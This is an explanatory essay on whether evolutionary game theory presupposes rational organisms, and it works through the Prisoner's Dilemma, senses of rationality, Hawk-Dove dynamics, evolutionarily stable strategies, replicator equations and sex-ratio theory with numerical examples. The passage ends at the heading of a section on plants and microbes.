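# Does evolutionary game theory presuppose that animals and plants make rational decisions?

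## What does game theory assume about its players, and what did biologists change?

Evolutionary game theory is a part of mathematical biology used to explain traits whose value to an organism depends on what other organisms do, such as how hard an animal fights for a territory, how many sons it has, or how tall a tree grows in a crowded wood. Its terms "player", "strategy" and "payoff" come from game theory, which mathematicians and economists had developed to study human decisions. That older theory assumes that the players are rational. Trees and bacteria are not rational, at least in the everyday sense, so people who meet the biological version often ask whether it rests on a false picture of nature.

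Biologists usually answer that natural selection does in their models what reasoning does in economists' models. Whether that answer holds depends on what classical game theory assumes about its players and which of those assumptions biologists dropped.

### A game between two rational players

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, game theory is the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes with respect to those players' preferences, including outcomes that none of them intended. To describe an interaction as a game, a theorist names the players, lists the strategies open to each, and assigns every player a number, the payoff, for each combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that fixes what the player will do in every situation the game can produce.

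The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate rooms and offers each one freedom in return for a confession that convicts the other. Another version is easier to calculate. Each of two players can give up 1 to give the other 3. Doing so is called cooperating, and declining is called defecting. Each player must decide without knowing what the other has done. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

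| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, because it saves the cost of paying. Game theorists call cooperation a strictly dominated strategy, which means that it does worse than some other available strategy whatever the others do. The same holds for player 2, so two rational players both defect and get 0 each, although both would have had 2 if both had cooperated. Riechert and Hammerstein (1983), in *Game Theory in the Ecological Context*, a review written for ecologists, describe the game with two prisoners and count the years each saves from a ten-year sentence. Their payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0 fall in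 the same order as 3, 2, 0 and −1, and the argument for confessing is the same.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. When both players defect, a player who alone switches to cooperation lowers their payoff from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who alone switches to defection raises their payoff from 2 to 3.

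The payoffs in classical game theory are utilities, numbers that express how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another. O'Connor's *Games in the Philosophy of Biology* recounts the standard justification for them, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, added to the 1947 edition of their book. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. Roughly, such a person can rank any two options, never ranks options in a circle, does not reverse a preference when the same gamble is mixed into both options, and is indifferent between any intermediate outcome and some gamble between the best and the worst.

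The last axiom lets us summarize what player 1 would choose in numbers, called utilities. We can arbitrarily assign 3 to her best outcome and −1 to her worst. If she is indifferent between mutual cooperation and a gamble with a three-in-four chance of the best outcome and a one-in-four chance of the worst, then mutual cooperation is worth ¾ × 3 + ¼ × (−1) = 2 to her. If she is indifferent between mutual defection and a gamble with the odds reversed, mutual defection is worth 0.

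Payoffs can therefore include anything a player cares about. Suppose that player 1 feels guilty when she exploits a cooperator, and that guilt cuts her payoff in that cell from 3 to 1. She now does best to match the other player, cooperating with a cooperator (2 against 1) and defecting against a defector (0 against −1). Neither of her strategies is dominated any more, so her best choice depends on what player 2 will do. His payoffs have not changed, so he will defect if he is rational, and she should defect too. To reach that conclusion, she must not only be rational herself but also know his payoffs and trust him to act on them. Larger games require more steps of this reasoning, until each player needs to know that the others know that everyone is rational. Game theorists call the limiting case, in which this chain of knowledge continues without end, common knowledge of rationality.

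Even this does not always determine what players will do. In O'Connor's example, two friends find their usual café shut, and each must guess which of two others the friend has gone to. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if not. Meeting at either café is a Nash equilibrium, and the payoffs give neither friend a reason to try one before the other. Riechert and Hammerstein defend the equilibrium idea by arguing that if there is a rational solution that each player expects the other to follow, it must consist of best replies to each other, because otherwise a player who expected it would profit by departing from it.

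Riechert and Hammerstein also stress that the theory prescribes what a fictitious person with unlimited powers of calculation and consistent preferences ought to do, and does not describe real people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern first meant to call their 1944 book "Theory of Rational Behaviour", according to the mathematician Karl Sigmund's history of the field, *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2005). Sigmund thinks that title would have obstructed later uses of the theory where nobody is rational. He also quotes a passage, unpublished for decades, from John Nash's doctoral thesis, which gives a second interpretation of the Nash equilibrium that Nash called "mass action". In this interpretation, large populations play the game repeatedly, and the participants need neither full knowledge of the game nor any ability to reason through it. They learn from experience how well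 each strategy does, and the average behaviour in each population forms an equilibrium. Nash had therefore interpreted the equilibrium in a way that required little reasoning from the players more than twenty years before biologists took it up, although his participants still had to learn.

### Three meanings of "rational"

Whether an oak tree can be rational depends on what "rational" means, and different disciplines use the word differently. The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished and named three senses in *Meanings of Rationality* (2006).

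PP-rationality is the sense of rationality common in philosophy and psychology. A belief or an action is PP-rational if someone reached it by reasoning from appropriate reasons. Only the process counts, so a true belief held on faith or reached by a lucky guess is not PP-rational. Digestion is not PP-rational either, however well it works, because a stomach does not reason.

Economists use "rational" in a sense that Kacelnik calls E-rationality. A chooser is E-rational if its choices are consistent enough to count as maximising some quantity, however it makes them and whether or not the quantity is worth having. Even an institution, which has no mind, can be E-rational if its decisions are consistent with one another. The four axioms behind utility are a test for this kind of rationality.

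In Kacelnik's biological sense of rationality, B-rationality, behaviour is rational if it maximises inclusive fitness in the circumstances in which it evolved. Fitness is expected reproductive success, and inclusive fitness also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. An oak tree can be B-rational just by growing and reproducing in the way that, among its ancestors, left the most descendants.

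Behaviour can easily be rational in one of these senses but not in another. An animal that always preferred the smaller of two meals would be perfectly consistent, but it would starve. In *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, a comment on a chapter by Kacelnik and two colleagues, Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) summarise the chapter's result that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour to be biologically adaptive.

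Someone who asks whether evolutionary game theory takes plants to be rational is nearly always asking about PP-rationality, that is, whether the theory assumes that plants weigh reasons. Classical game theory falls somewhere between PP-rationality and E-rationality. An economist can say that players only behave as if they maximise utility, and that they need only make consistent choices. That defence is enough for the original Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is harder to maintain for the version with the guilty player, who reaches her answer by forming a belief about someone else's reasons.

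### What biologists borrowed and what they replaced

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces a kind of strategic thinking in biology to R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 explained why males and females are about equally common even in species where most males never mate. When females outnumber males, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who tend to produce sons have more grandchildren. When males outnumber females, parents who tend to produce daughters have more. Fisher did not mention games, but he described what biologists now call frequency-dependent selection, in which the fitness of a type depends on how common it and the other types are.

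Richard Lewontin, a population geneticist, brought the vocabulary of game theory into evolutionary biology with *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1961). He treated a whole population as the player and its probability of surviving one more generation as its utility. He proposed that natural populations would show a maximin strategy, the one whose worst result is least bad. By this rule, a population with a 90 per cent chance of surviving any year, wet or dry, has a better strategy than one with a 99 per cent chance in wet years and 60 per cent in dry ones. In his worked model, two versions of a gene responded differently to different environments. The species did best when each population carried only one version and different populations carried different versions. A mixture within a population harmed the species, even though individuals with one copy of each version had the steadiest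 fitness.

Few biologists followed Lewontin in the next ten years. According to Sigmund, his approach left out competition within the population, and with it the way a strategy's success depends on its frequency. A variant that out-reproduces its neighbours can spread while making the whole population more likely to die out, and a model whose only player is the population cannot show this. The British biologist John Maynard Smith (1982) made the same distinction in a book that shares Lewontin's title. He described Lewontin's species as playing against nature, whereas in his own models the members of a population play against each other.

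Those models began with the puzzle of why animals hold back in fights. Male mule deer crash antlers furiously but do not attack when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. Zoologists had explained this restraint as being for the good of the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) instead looked for an advantage to the individual. Their collaboration followed an earlier manuscript by Price on retaliation in animal contests, which Maynard Smith had refereed and judged too long for *Nature*.

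Their paper keeps the terms of game theory but redefines them. A payoff measures what a contest contributes to an individual's reproductive success: 60 for winning, −100 for a serious injury, −2 for a scratch, and up to 20 for time and energy saved. A strategy is a set of rules that fixes the probability of each move (a harmless tactic, a dangerous tactic or a retreat) given what has happened so far in the contest. The contestants in the paper's simulation were routines in a computer program, so the results did not depend on any animal deliberating. The solution they sought was an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade by selection once nearly every individual has it.

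Biologists did not always keep the language of choice separate from claims about populations. Maynard Smith and Price ask how a contestant "should choose" how long to persist when neither side can injure the other. Their answer describes a population in which either individuals differ genetically in how long they persist, in certain proportions, or each individual varies its persistence from one contest to the next in those same proportions.

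Classical game theory assumes that players behave rationally and by some criterion of self-interest. In his 1982 book, Maynard Smith wrote that this assumption "would clearly be out of place in an evolutionary context". He replaced rationality with population dynamics and stability, and self-interest with Darwinian fitness. "Population dynamics" here means the changes from one generation to the next in how common each inherited type is, as types with higher payoffs leave more offspring.

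Hansell (1980), in *Game Theory and Evolution*, described how one axiom of Nash's bargaining theory changes in an evolutionary game. The axiom, "individual rationality", requires each player to try to maximise utility, given what the others do. In an evolutionary game, Hansell wrote, it becomes a condition on where strategies come from. The strategy an individual "chooses" is one that succeeded before, an ordinary genetic recombination of such strategies, or occasionally a mutant. This condition does not require the individual to try to maximise anything.

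According to Riechert and Hammerstein, classical game theory deals mostly with decisions that humans make by thinking, while the biological version deals with decisions "made by" natural selection. Individual plants and animals are "merely the performers of an inherited program", and "decision" refers to the long-term outcome of selection under given conditions. They also thought that biologists had exaggerated the difference between the theories. Maynard Smith had contrasted the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) with the maximin rule, which had not been central to classical theory since Nash. The proper comparison is with the Nash equilibrium, and every ESS is a Nash equilibrium. Both theories also explain outcomes by the success of individuals, not groups.

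Biologists kept the word "strategic" with little change in meaning. By O'Connor's definition, a situation is strategic if it involves several actors and each is affected by what the others do, which is as true of bacteria as of people. She observes that bacteria signal to one another with little deliberation. She adds that evolutionary modellers often pay little attention to what each player knows, which classical theorists must specify. Players who calculate need that knowledge, but it matters much less in evolutionary models, where selection acts on how the strategies perform.

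In the first chapter of his book, Maynard Smith also explained when biologists need game theory by comparing the wings of soaring birds with the way the same birds disperse. To explain the wing, a biologist needs to know about air, lift, drag and feathers, and can ignore the other birds, so ordinary optimisation is enough. Dispersal calls for game theory because it depends on where the other birds go, which affects competition and the chance of finding a mate. Biologists use game theory because of this frequency dependence, regardless of how clever the animal is.

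Maynard Smith freely used human analogies to suggest hypotheses, but he ruled out any hypothesis that a biologist could not restate as a population model. Ridley quoted this rule in his 1983 review of the book for the *London Review of Books*, and added that biologists who write of "strategies" and "decisions" do not mean that animals consciously calculate.

### Fitness in place of utility

Of the biologists' changes, replacing utility with reproductive success most affects how a game describes the world. Economists infer a player's utilities from her choices, so if she does something unexpected, they can revise the utilities to fit. O'Connor mentions the old complaint that this is circular, because players act to get utility and utility is whatever players act to get. She thinks this is less of a problem in evolutionary models. A biologist can in principle count the descendants of individuals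 with a trait, without first observing any choice, and can find that a model's payoffs were wrong.

Fitness can also be compared between individuals, whereas utility in the standard theory cannot. Multiplying all of player 1's utilities by ten while leaving player 2's alone doesn't change the reasoning about the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player compares only his or her own payoffs under different strategies. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3. If these payoffs are utilities, the difference of 4 has no meaning. If they are changes in the expected number of offspring, the defector can expect four more than the cooperator, and defectors become more common in the next generation. Selection acts on such differences between individuals, so the biological theory needs a common scale that the classical theory did not.

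The guilty player's feelings lowered her utility, which changed the solution of the game. In a biological game, payoffs are measured in fitness, so an animal's guilt would affect them only if it altered how many offspring the animal or its relatives leave. The same is true of what the animal wants.

In the preface to his book, Maynard Smith wrote that game theory had, paradoxically, proved easier to apply to biology than to economics. One reason he gave was that the theory needs a single scale for payoffs as different as money, the risk of death and the pleasures of a clear conscience. He considered utility "a somewhat artificial and uncomfortable concept" for this purpose, whereas fitness supplied a natural scale. Ridley added that nobody doubts that natural selection produces animal behaviour, but it is far from clear that rational choice produces human economic behaviour.

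Fitness can be measured in principle but is often hard to measure in practice. It is an expected number, so counting one animal's offspring is not enough to determine it, and field biologists often have to use substitutes such as food gained or matings won. Theorists have also disagreed about which number to use. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, notes that Lewontin was already weighing the growth rate of individual types against the average fitness of a population. Van Cleve proposes invasion fitness as the counterpart of utility. It measures how well a rare mutant gene does in a population where nearly all individuals carry a different version, and he adds that it is functionally equivalent to a form of inclusive fitness. These disagreements are about how to count descendants, and settling them does not require knowing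 what the organism prefers.

### Three claims that need separate answers

A theory presupposes a claim only if its derivations fail without that claim. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, both players still defect if we drop the premise that each expects the other to be rational, because defecting is better whatever the other does. The derivation therefore does not presuppose that expectation, even if the textbook mentions it. In the version with the guilty player, the derivation fails without the premise, because her best move depends on the other player's move, which she can no longer predict.

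The question whether evolutionary game theory presupposes rational organisms runs together three claims:

- (a) The models need organisms that deliberate.
- (b) Selection ends where rational players would end.
- (c) Real organisms choose consistently.

Claim (a) concerns PP-rationality and the premises of the models, and it can be settled by checking whether a derivation includes an organism that deliberates. Claim (b) compares the results of two theories. It could be true in every case without any organism having reasoned about anything, and Ridley meant something like it when he wrote that animals evolve "much as if they were making rational decisions". It could also be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evolutionary models in which strictly dominated strategies, which no rational player would use, persist.

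Claim (c) concerns E-rationality, and only experiments on living animals can settle it. A bird with circular preferences (it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X) is evidence against (c). It is evidence against an evolutionary model only if the model's results depend on the assumption that animals choose consistently.

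## How can selection reach a stable strategy when nobody chooses it?

We can settle claim (a), that the models need organisms that deliberate, by working through one model and looking for the deliberation. Biologists usually start with the Hawk-Dove game. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) sets it out with two strategies, which makes it easy to work by hand. The earlier simulation by Maynard Smith and Price had five strategies and needed a computer.

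### The Hawk-Dove game

Two animals of the same species compete for a resource, such as a territory, that would raise the winner's expected number of offspring by V. "Hawk" and "Dove" are two ways of behaving in such a contest. A Hawk keeps attacking until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove displays, but retreats if its opponent attacks. An injury lowers an animal's expected number of offspring by C.

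When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V and an even chance of losing C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets V, and the Dove gets 0. When two Doves meet, one of them eventually gives way, and each gets V/2 on average. If V is 2 and C is 4, so that an injury costs more than the resource is worth, the payoffs to the animal on the left are:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
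|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that every animal has one contest in its life, that it would leave five offspring without the contest, and that its offspring behave in contests as it did. The baseline of five is there so that a negative payoff doesn't lead to a negative number of offspring.

If 10 per cent of a population are Hawks and opponents meet at random, a Hawk's fitness is 5 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 6.7, and a Dove's is 5 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9. Out of every 100 animals, the 10 Hawks leave 67 offspring and the 90 Doves leave 531. Hawks make up 67 of the 598 offspring, or 11.2 per cent of the next generation. (Accidents that kill both types at the same rate can keep the population from growing without changing these shares.) Repeating the calculation gives the following figures.

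| Generation | Share of Hawks | Fitness of a Hawk | Fitness of a Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 6.70 | 5.90 |
| 1 | 11.2% | 6.66 | 5.89 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 6.63 | 5.88 |
| 5 | 16.8% | 6.50 | 5.83 |
| 10 | 24.9% | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| 20 | 38.3% | 5.85 | 5.62 |
| 40 | 48.1% | 5.56 | 5.52 |
| Limit | 50.0% | 5.50 | 5.50 |

Hawks do well at first because nearly all their opponents are Doves. As Hawks become more common, they meet each other more often and their advantage shrinks. If the population starts with 90 per cent Hawks instead, a Hawk's fitness is 4.3 and a Dove's is 5.1, and the share of Hawks falls to 88.4 per cent in one generation. For any share p of Hawks, a Hawk's fitness minus a Dove's is (V − pC)/2. The difference is zero when p equals V/C, which is 2/4 here. If V is larger than C, the difference is positive at every value of p, and Hawks take over completely.

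No animal changes its behaviour during these forty generations. A Hawk in generation 40 attacks exactly as its ancestors did, but Hawks have become more common. Neither rule of behaviour includes the 50 per cent figure, and no animal uses it. The population doesn't benefit either, since average fitness falls from 5.98 to 5.5, and a population of only Doves would average 6. Van Cleve notes that population geneticists had already shown that frequency-dependent selection can lower average fitness.

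### What makes a strategy stable

A population can stop changing and still be easy to disturb. Biologists therefore also ask what happens when a mutant with a different strategy turns up. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, gave an exact test for whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable (an ESS). Write E(I, J) for the average payoff to strategy I against an opponent with strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these conditions holds:

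- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The conditions follow from comparing fitnesses. If a small share ε of the population has strategy J, the fitness of I exceeds that of J by

(1 − ε)[E(I, I) − E(J, I)] + ε[E(I, J) − E(J, J)].

While J is rare, nearly every opponent is an I, so the first bracket determines which strategy has higher fitness unless it is exactly zero. In that case, the rare contests against J determine which is fitter.

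The simulation by Maynard Smith and Price shows why the tie-break matters. Their Retaliator strategy fights back when attacked but does not normally start a dangerous fight, while their Mouse strategy never fights back. In a population of these two types no one starts a fight, so they behave identically and both average a payoff of 29.0 per contest. Selection therefore cannot remove Mouse, and its share can drift upwards by chance. Once Mouse passes 7 per cent, a third strategy, which occasionally attacks to see whether the opponent will fight back, does better than Retaliator and replaces it as the main type. Maynard Smith and Price still called Retaliator an ESS, although it fails the tie-break condition they give later in the paper.

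In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, neither Hawk nor Dove is an ESS, because a Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks get −1, and a Hawk among Doves gets 2 while the Doves get 1. A mixed strategy plays each of several simple ("pure") strategies with a fixed probability. Suppose every animal plays Hawk in a random half of its contests and Dove in the rest. Against such an opponent, playing Hawk gets ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = ½, and playing Dove gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. Any mutant therefore gets ½ against the common type, the same as the common type gets against itself, so whether this mixed strategy is an ESS depends on the tie-break.

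Let the mutant play Hawk with probability q. Against the mutant, playing Hawk gets 2 − 3q on average and playing Dove gets 1 − q. The half-and-half strategy gets the average of these, 3/2 − 2q. The mutant, when it meets another of its kind, gets q(2 − 3q) + (1 − q)(1 − q) = 1 − 2q². The difference is

3/2 − 2q − (1 − 2q²) = 2(½ − q)².

This square is positive for every q except ½, which is the common strategy, so the half-and-half strategy is an ESS. But the selection that protects it can be very weak. If 1 per cent of the population are mutants that always play Hawk, their fitness is lower than the common type's by 1 per cent of ½, or 0.005 offspring. If the mutants play Hawk with probability 0.6, the difference is only 0.0002.

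Maynard Smith and Parker point out that a strategy can be shown to be an ESS only against a specified set of alternatives. They mention that Gale and Eaves found a second stable outcome among the strategies Maynard Smith and Price had considered. It is a mixture of Hawks and "Bullies", which attack but retreat if the opponent fights back. The outcome a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved. Selection can act only on variants that have arisen, whereas a person choosing a strategy could think of options nobody has tried.

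### Who does the mixing

The 50 per cent in the table came from a population of fixed types, half Hawks for life and half Doves, whereas the ESS calculation assumed identical animals that each vary their behaviour. Maynard Smith and Parker accept that a species can realise a mixed ESS in either way. In both populations a quarter of contests are between two Hawks, half between a Hawk and a Dove, and a quarter between two Doves, so the average payoff is ½. A biologist would have to follow individual animals through several contests to tell the two populations apart.

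An animal can randomise its behaviour without reasoning. Maynard Smith and Parker also discuss the "war of attrition", a contest in which neither animal can hurt the other, the one that persists longer wins, and both lose fitness the longer they persist. No fixed persistence time is an ESS, because a mutant that waited slightly longer would win every contest. At the ESS, persistence times vary, with short times more common than long ones. If x is the fitness an animal would lose before giving up, its probability density is (1/V)e^(−x/V), where V is the value of the prize. To produce this distribution, an animal only needs to have the same small chance of giving up at each moment, so it does not have to calculate the distribution or remember how long it has waited. Selection adjusts that chance to the value of the prize.

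Mixing is harder to explain in a reasoning player than in an evolving population. A player whose opponent plays Hawk half the time gets a payoff of ½ from either move, so it has no reason to play Hawk in exactly half of its contests. In a population, any departure from 50 per cent changes the payoffs. If the share of Hawks rises above half, Doves leave more offspring than Hawks, and the share falls again.

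### The equilibria with one Hawk and one Dove

The Hawk-Dove game also has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, in which one player plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, because the Hawk would get 1 instead of 2 and the Dove would get −1 instead of 0. The game has no symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies, because either of two Hawks would gain by switching to Dove and either of two Doves would gain by switching to Hawk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that the game has no Nash equilibria in pure strategies, but this is true only of symmetric equilibria.

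A population cannot settle on either of these if its animals meet at random and cannot tell their roles apart, because no inherited rule can then make one contestant attack and the other retreat in every contest. Such a rule becomes possible if the contestants differ in a way that both can detect. Suppose that one always arrives at the territory first, and that each animal is first in half of its contests. Two animals with the rule "attack if first, retreat if second" never fight, and each gets 2 in half of its contests and 0 in the rest, an average of 1. Against animals with this rule, a mutant that always plays Hawk gets 2 when it is first and −1 when it is second, an average of ½. A mutant that always plays Dove also averages ½. The rule is therefore an ESS, and the half-and-half strategy no longer is.

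Maynard Smith remarked that rational beings in a contest of persistence would agree to toss a coin, with the loser retreating at once. He then showed that selection can establish an equivalent convention, "attack if first, retreat if second", without any agreement, even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. The opposite rule is equally stable in his model, and whichever rule becomes established first will persist. The animals must be able to detect who arrived first, which the basic game doesn't require, but they don't need to understand why the rule works.

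### The replicator dynamics

The table of generations follows a single example, but Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived a general equation for how the shares of strategies change over time. Theorists now call it the replicator dynamics, and deriving it takes little more than the rule for differentiating a fraction.

Let nᵢ be the number of individuals with strategy i and N the size of the whole population, so that the strategy's share is xᵢ = nᵢ/N. Taylor and Jonker assume that individuals reproduce without sex, keep one strategy for life, and have offspring with the same strategy. If the individuals with strategy i multiply at the rate rᵢ, then dnᵢ/dt = rᵢnᵢ. The population as a whole grows at the average rate r̄, in which each strategy's rate counts in proportion to its share. Differentiating xᵢ gives

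dxᵢ/dt = (dnᵢ/dt)/N − nᵢ(dN/dt)/N² = xᵢrᵢ − xᵢr̄ = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Taylor and Jonker then set the growth rate equal to the strategy's fitness in the game. A strategy's share grows when its fitness is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. The baseline of five offspring cancels out because it raises rᵢ and r̄ equally.

With a share x of Hawks, the example becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

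The right-hand side is zero when x is 0, ½ or 1. It is positive between 0 and ½ and negative between ½ and 1, so x moves towards ½ in any population that contains both types. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, classify two-strategy games by this equation. Hawk-Dove belongs to the class they call coexistence, in which each strategy does better than the other when rare. Taylor and Jonker note that with two strategies, resisting mutants and returning to equilibrium after a disturbance are equivalent. With three or more strategies, they are not always equivalent, and the results of selection can differ from the Nash equilibria of classical theory.

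The average appears in the term rᵢ − r̄ only because the shares must add up to one, so a type that multiplies more slowly than average becomes a smaller part of the total. The term resembles a rational player's comparison of a strategy with the alternatives, but no organism in the derivation makes that comparison. The same subtraction appears in the equation for two strains of bacteria growing in a flask at different constant rates, where no game is involved.

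The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the equation differently. It suggests that if cooperators do worse than average, one would expect some of the population to switch to defecting, and it leaves open whether this describes biological or cultural evolution. In biological evolution, individuals do not switch strategies. The same equation can also describe a different process in which individuals imitate successful neighbours, which does involve a kind of choice.

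### What the derivation assumes

The calculation for Hawks and Doves used the following assumptions.

| Assumption | What it does in the calculation |
|---|---|
| The population contains both Hawks and Doves. | Without variation, the shares cannot change. |
| Offspring behave as their parent did. | The 67 offspring of Hawks count as 67 Hawks. |
| Contests affect the number of offspring. | Hawks leave 6.7 offspring each and Doves 5.9. |
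| Contestants are equally strong and the resource is worth the same to both. | Each of two Hawks has an even chance of winning, and V and C are the same for all. |
| Animals meet at random. | A Hawk's chance of meeting a Hawk equals the share of Hawks. |
| The population is very large. | Each type leaves the average number of offspring expected of it, with no luck involved. |

All of these concern what animals inherit, whom they meet and how many offspring they have. None is a belief, a preference or a comparison of options. The most mental ability the model requires is for a Dove to retreat when its opponent attacks, which takes a sense organ and a reflex. If Doves did think about their situation, the result would be the same as long as they and their offspring still retreated. The derivation does not need deliberation, so the model does not presuppose it. Traulsen and Hauert make the same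 point about strategies that genes encode, writing that reproduction "does not require rational agents" or other cognitive abilities.

Some of these assumptions are unrealistic, and dropping them changes the results. Traulsen and Hauert replace the very large population with a finite one, in which a type can spread or die out by chance. In a population of N individuals, a single mutant with no advantage or disadvantage has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over. Even where the replicator equation predicts that Hawks and Doves coexist for ever, one type will eventually disappear from a finite population. The average time this takes grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population the mixture can last practically for ever. If neighbours tend to be relatives, meetings are not random, and biologists must also count effects on relatives. None of these changes requires the organisms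 to reason.

### Sons and daughters

The sex ratio is an older case, and one where it is harder to imagine the organism making a decision. Fisher argued that selection favours whichever sex is scarce. Suppose a generation has 200 males and 800 females, and each female has five offspring. Each of the 4,000 offspring has one father, so the average male has 20 offspring while the average female has 5.

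Three parents from the generation before, each with five offspring, can expect different numbers of grandchildren. A parent with five daughters can expect 25. A parent with one son and four daughters, the typical family, can expect 20 + 20 = 40. A parent with five sons can expect 100. Any inherited tendency to have sons therefore spreads, and males become less scarce. When there are 500 males and 500 females, the average male and the average female both have five offspring, so every family of five yields 25 grandchildren, whatever its mix of sons and daughters. If a tendency to have sons spread further, males would become the more common sex, and the parents of daughters would have more grandchildren. Fisher's equilibrium thus has the same form as the mixed ESS in the Hawk-Dove game, where all the alternatives do equally well at equilibrium and any alternative that becomes more common than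 its equilibrium frequency does worse. If one sex takes more resources to raise than the other, selection equalises the total resources spent on each sex instead of their numbers.

The same reasoning applies to the northern elephant seal, the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a species in which most males never mate. If only one male in ten mates in the population of 500 males and 500 females, each of those males fathers 50 offspring and the rest father none, so the average is still five per male. A son gives a parent a small chance of very many grandchildren, while a daughter more reliably gives a few, but the average number is the same.

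No parent needs to know the population's sex ratio, and a parent in the example could not act on that knowledge if its genes fixed its tendency to have sons. That tendency spreads or declines depending on how many offspring the parent's sons and daughters later have.

According to Sigmund, W. D. Hamilton's 1967 paper on unusual sex ratios was the first to use game theory explicitly for competition within a species. Hamilton looked for what he called an "unbeatable" sex ratio, which Van Cleve describes as one that resists invasion by any alternative. Maynard Smith wrote that his approach owed more to Hamilton and to Robert MacArthur's 1965 paper on sex ratios than to Lewontin's games against nature.

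One of Hamilton's cases concerned parasitoids, insects whose young develop inside the body of another insect. Suppose two females each lay eight eggs in the same host, and the young mate with each other before the daughters fly off to lay their eggs. A son can then fertilise only the daughters from his host. A female's success can be measured by adding the number of her daughters to the number of daughters, her own or the other female's, that her sons fertilise.

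If both females have four sons and four daughters, each scores 4 + 4 = 8. If one is instead a mutant with two sons and six daughters, her sons make up two of the six males and fertilise a third of the ten daughters, so she scores 6 + 3.3 = 9.3. The other female in that host scores 10.7, but most others of her type share a host with their own type and score 8, so the mutant type spreads.

Once all females have two sons and six daughters, each scores 12. A mutant with one son then scores 11.3, and a mutant with three sons scores 11.6. The unbeatable ratio is one son to three daughters, rather than Fisher's equal numbers, because brothers compete with each other for mates and an extra son takes some of his matings from his own brothers. If two females usually lay in each host, an inherited tendency to lay one male egg in four is enough, and a female does not need to understand why or count the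 males in the host.

### What the models assume about heredity

All these calculations assume that offspring resemble their parents closely enough for a successful strategy to become more common. The simplest versions assume that each strategy has its own type of individual, which reproduces itself exactly. Most animals and many plants have two parents, though, and their strategies may depend on many genes. Biologists generally ignore this complication and look for the ESS as if each strategy were inherited exactly. Van Cleve traces the name for this practice, the phenotypic gambit, to Alan Grafen in 1984. The phenotype is an organism's actual traits, as opposed to its genes, and the practice is a gambit because the biologist knowingly takes a risk in return for a simpler model.

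Mathematicians have since shown that in a large population in which each animal carries two copies of a gene and mates at random, the ESS is also a stable outcome of the genetic model, provided that some combination of the available gene versions can produce it. Sometimes no combination can. Suppose that a gene has two versions, A and B, and that only animals with one copy of each are Hawks. If A has frequency p, random mating makes the share of Hawks 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. If V is 3 and C is 4, the ESS is 75 per cent Hawks, but the population gets stuck at 50 per cent, even though Hawks leave more offspring than Doves there. A Hawk that understood the game could not change this, because half of its offspring with another Hawk would still be Doves.

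The population can escape if a new version of the gene appears that makes every carrier a Hawk. This version spreads, and the share of Hawks rises towards 75 per cent. Van Cleve distinguishes this long-term evolution, in which new mutations keep arriving, from the short-term reshuffling of genes already present. He reports a proof that, in a large, randomly mating population where two genes influence which of two behaviours an animal shows, any state that no new mutation can invade is an ESS. The proof assumes that payoffs are averages over the two behaviours and that mutations are rare enough for the population to settle between mutations. The gambit is therefore more reliable as a claim about where evolution ends up after many mutations than as a forecast for the next hundred generations.

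Sexual reproduction can also interfere with selection by breaking up successful combinations of genes. When the effect of one gene depends on which versions of other genes an animal carries, fitter genotypes therefore do not necessarily become more common. Maynard Smith and Parker found a similar difficulty in the war of attrition, where most kinds of sexual inheritance could not maintain the spread of persistence times that the ESS requires. Their simulations suggested that such a population comes as close to the ESS as its genetic system allows.

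Van Cleve notes that an equal sex ratio is the ESS in a large, randomly mating population if the gene that controls the ratio is on an ordinary chromosome, but not necessarily if it is on a sex chromosome. In mammals, fathers pass the Y chromosome only to their sons. A variant on the Y chromosome that made a father have only sons would therefore pass to all his offspring instead of half of them. Because daughters don't inherit it, the variant would keep spreading after males outnumbered females, and the population could run out of females.

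## Do the models work for plants and microbes, which have no brain to deliberate with?

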